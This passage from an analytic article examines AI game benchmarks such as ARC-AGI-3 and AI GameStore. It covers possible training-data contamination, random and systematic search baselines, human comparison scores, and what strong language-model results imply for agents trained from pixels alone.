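The scores in the table for VISTA and the program-writing systems all come from public games. *ARC-AGI-3* rejects such scores as a measure of progress toward general intelligence. To show why, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% by replaying recorded human moves. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize used hidden tasks in its earlier puzzles to avoid this problem.

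Han and colleagues acknowledge that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so the games could have been in their training data. Two observations suggest that the models were not just repeating memorised solutions. A model that knew the solutions would not need a complete record of past screens, yet Sol scored only 70.05 without one. Its only imperfect result was in ls20, one of the first games available to outside researchers, which had more time than most to leak into training data. Partial knowledge of the games could still have helped, and a test on hidden games would be more convincing.

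Even when the test games are hidden, a company could generate thousands of similar games and train its model on them. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly identified the colours that ARC puzzles assign to each number, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private games can't come from memorising the public ones, but it could come partly from practice on games of the same type. Goertzel earlier made a similar objection to DQN, that a system can be tuned to a kind of game without being tuned to any single one.

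A player can pass a first level without understanding the game. Random play solves the first level of ls20 about once in 355 attempts, and the designers accept occasional luck in tutorials. But in a game with six levels, the first is worth 1/21 of the score, so a player that finished only that level would get at most about 5%. For later levels, ARC Prize checked that a million random moves did not produce a win.

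Systematic search does better than random moves. In a preview competition in 2025, the second-placed system kept a map of every screen it reached and scored 6.71% on three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% by learning which moves change the screen. Simple strategies can therefore pass some levels, but these results don't suggest that they could finish most of the games, let alone in fewer moves than people.

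### Games that people made for people

ARC-AGI-3 covers a narrow range of games, all played on the same small grid and all turn-based. AI GameStore, another benchmark from 2026, is meant to provide a more natural sample. It is based on the premise that games designed for people are a good sample of what general intelligence has to handle, because together they draw on so many human abilities. Schaul and colleagues made a similar case in 2011, though they wanted a program to generate the games. Human games favour the abilities people have and enjoy using, so a sample of them measures how human-like a system's range is rather than its range across all possible environments.

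AI GameStore compares models with 106 people recruited online. Each person played ten randomly assigned games for two minutes each, and the median human score in each game is set to 100. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, models receive a description of the game and its controls. The benchmark combines a model's scores across games with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. A system that scored 400 in one game and 25 in another would get √(400 × 25) = 100, so an overall score of 100 doesn't mean that a system matches the median person in every game.

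Han and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol with VISTA on the benchmark's ten public games. Its totals in three runs were 120, 149 and 140, so it did better overall than the median person. But two minutes is very little practice; people in Tsividis and colleagues' experiments took about five minutes to make real progress in Frostbite. The standard procedure also pauses the game while the model computes, a convenience Carmack objected to in Atari research.

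Sol with the VISTA harness needs fewer moves than people in almost every public ARC-AGI-3 game, but it did much worse on 39 puzzles that most people find easy, which involve solving a maze or following one of several tangled lines. Sol got 63% right with VISTA and 41% without it, while people got 92%.

### What this means for agents trained from pixels alone

These results show that neural networks can explore an unfamiliar game, work out its rules and goal, and carry the rules into new levels. Critics of Atari agents could once point out that no system did all this. But the models had learned from enormous amounts of text, images and code before their first ARC game, so their success is not evidence that a system can learn to do this from screen images and a score alone.

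The closest thing to a pixel-trained agent in ARC-AGI-3 was StochasticGoose, a four-layer convolutional network that used reinforcement learning. It scored 12.58% in the preview, while the best language model scored 0.5% at the release in March 2026, although the games were different. StochasticGoose learned which moves had an effect, but not what the effects were for. BBF, one of the most efficient Atari agents, trains for 100,000 decisions on each game. That is about 146 times the median human total for a public ARC-AGI-3 game, and ARC Prize's tests would stop BBF long before it had learned anything useful.

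Compared with DQN, today's models have larger networks, far more varied training and a much longer memory, and they can reason before they act. No experiment has tested these differences separately in ARC-AGI-3, so it is not clear which of them the Atari agents needed. The VISTA results suggest that memory matters a lot, since Sol's score rose from 51.66 to 94.10 as it gained a continuous conversation, notes and a record of past screens. AdA, which had no training on text before its reinforcement learning, also learned new games by using its memory while its weights stayed fixed. So an agent may not need pretraining to learn a new game quickly, at least when it has practised games from the same family. But AdA's tasks were much alike, and nobody has shown that this kind of training alone would prepare an agent for games as different from one another as those in ARC-AGI-3.
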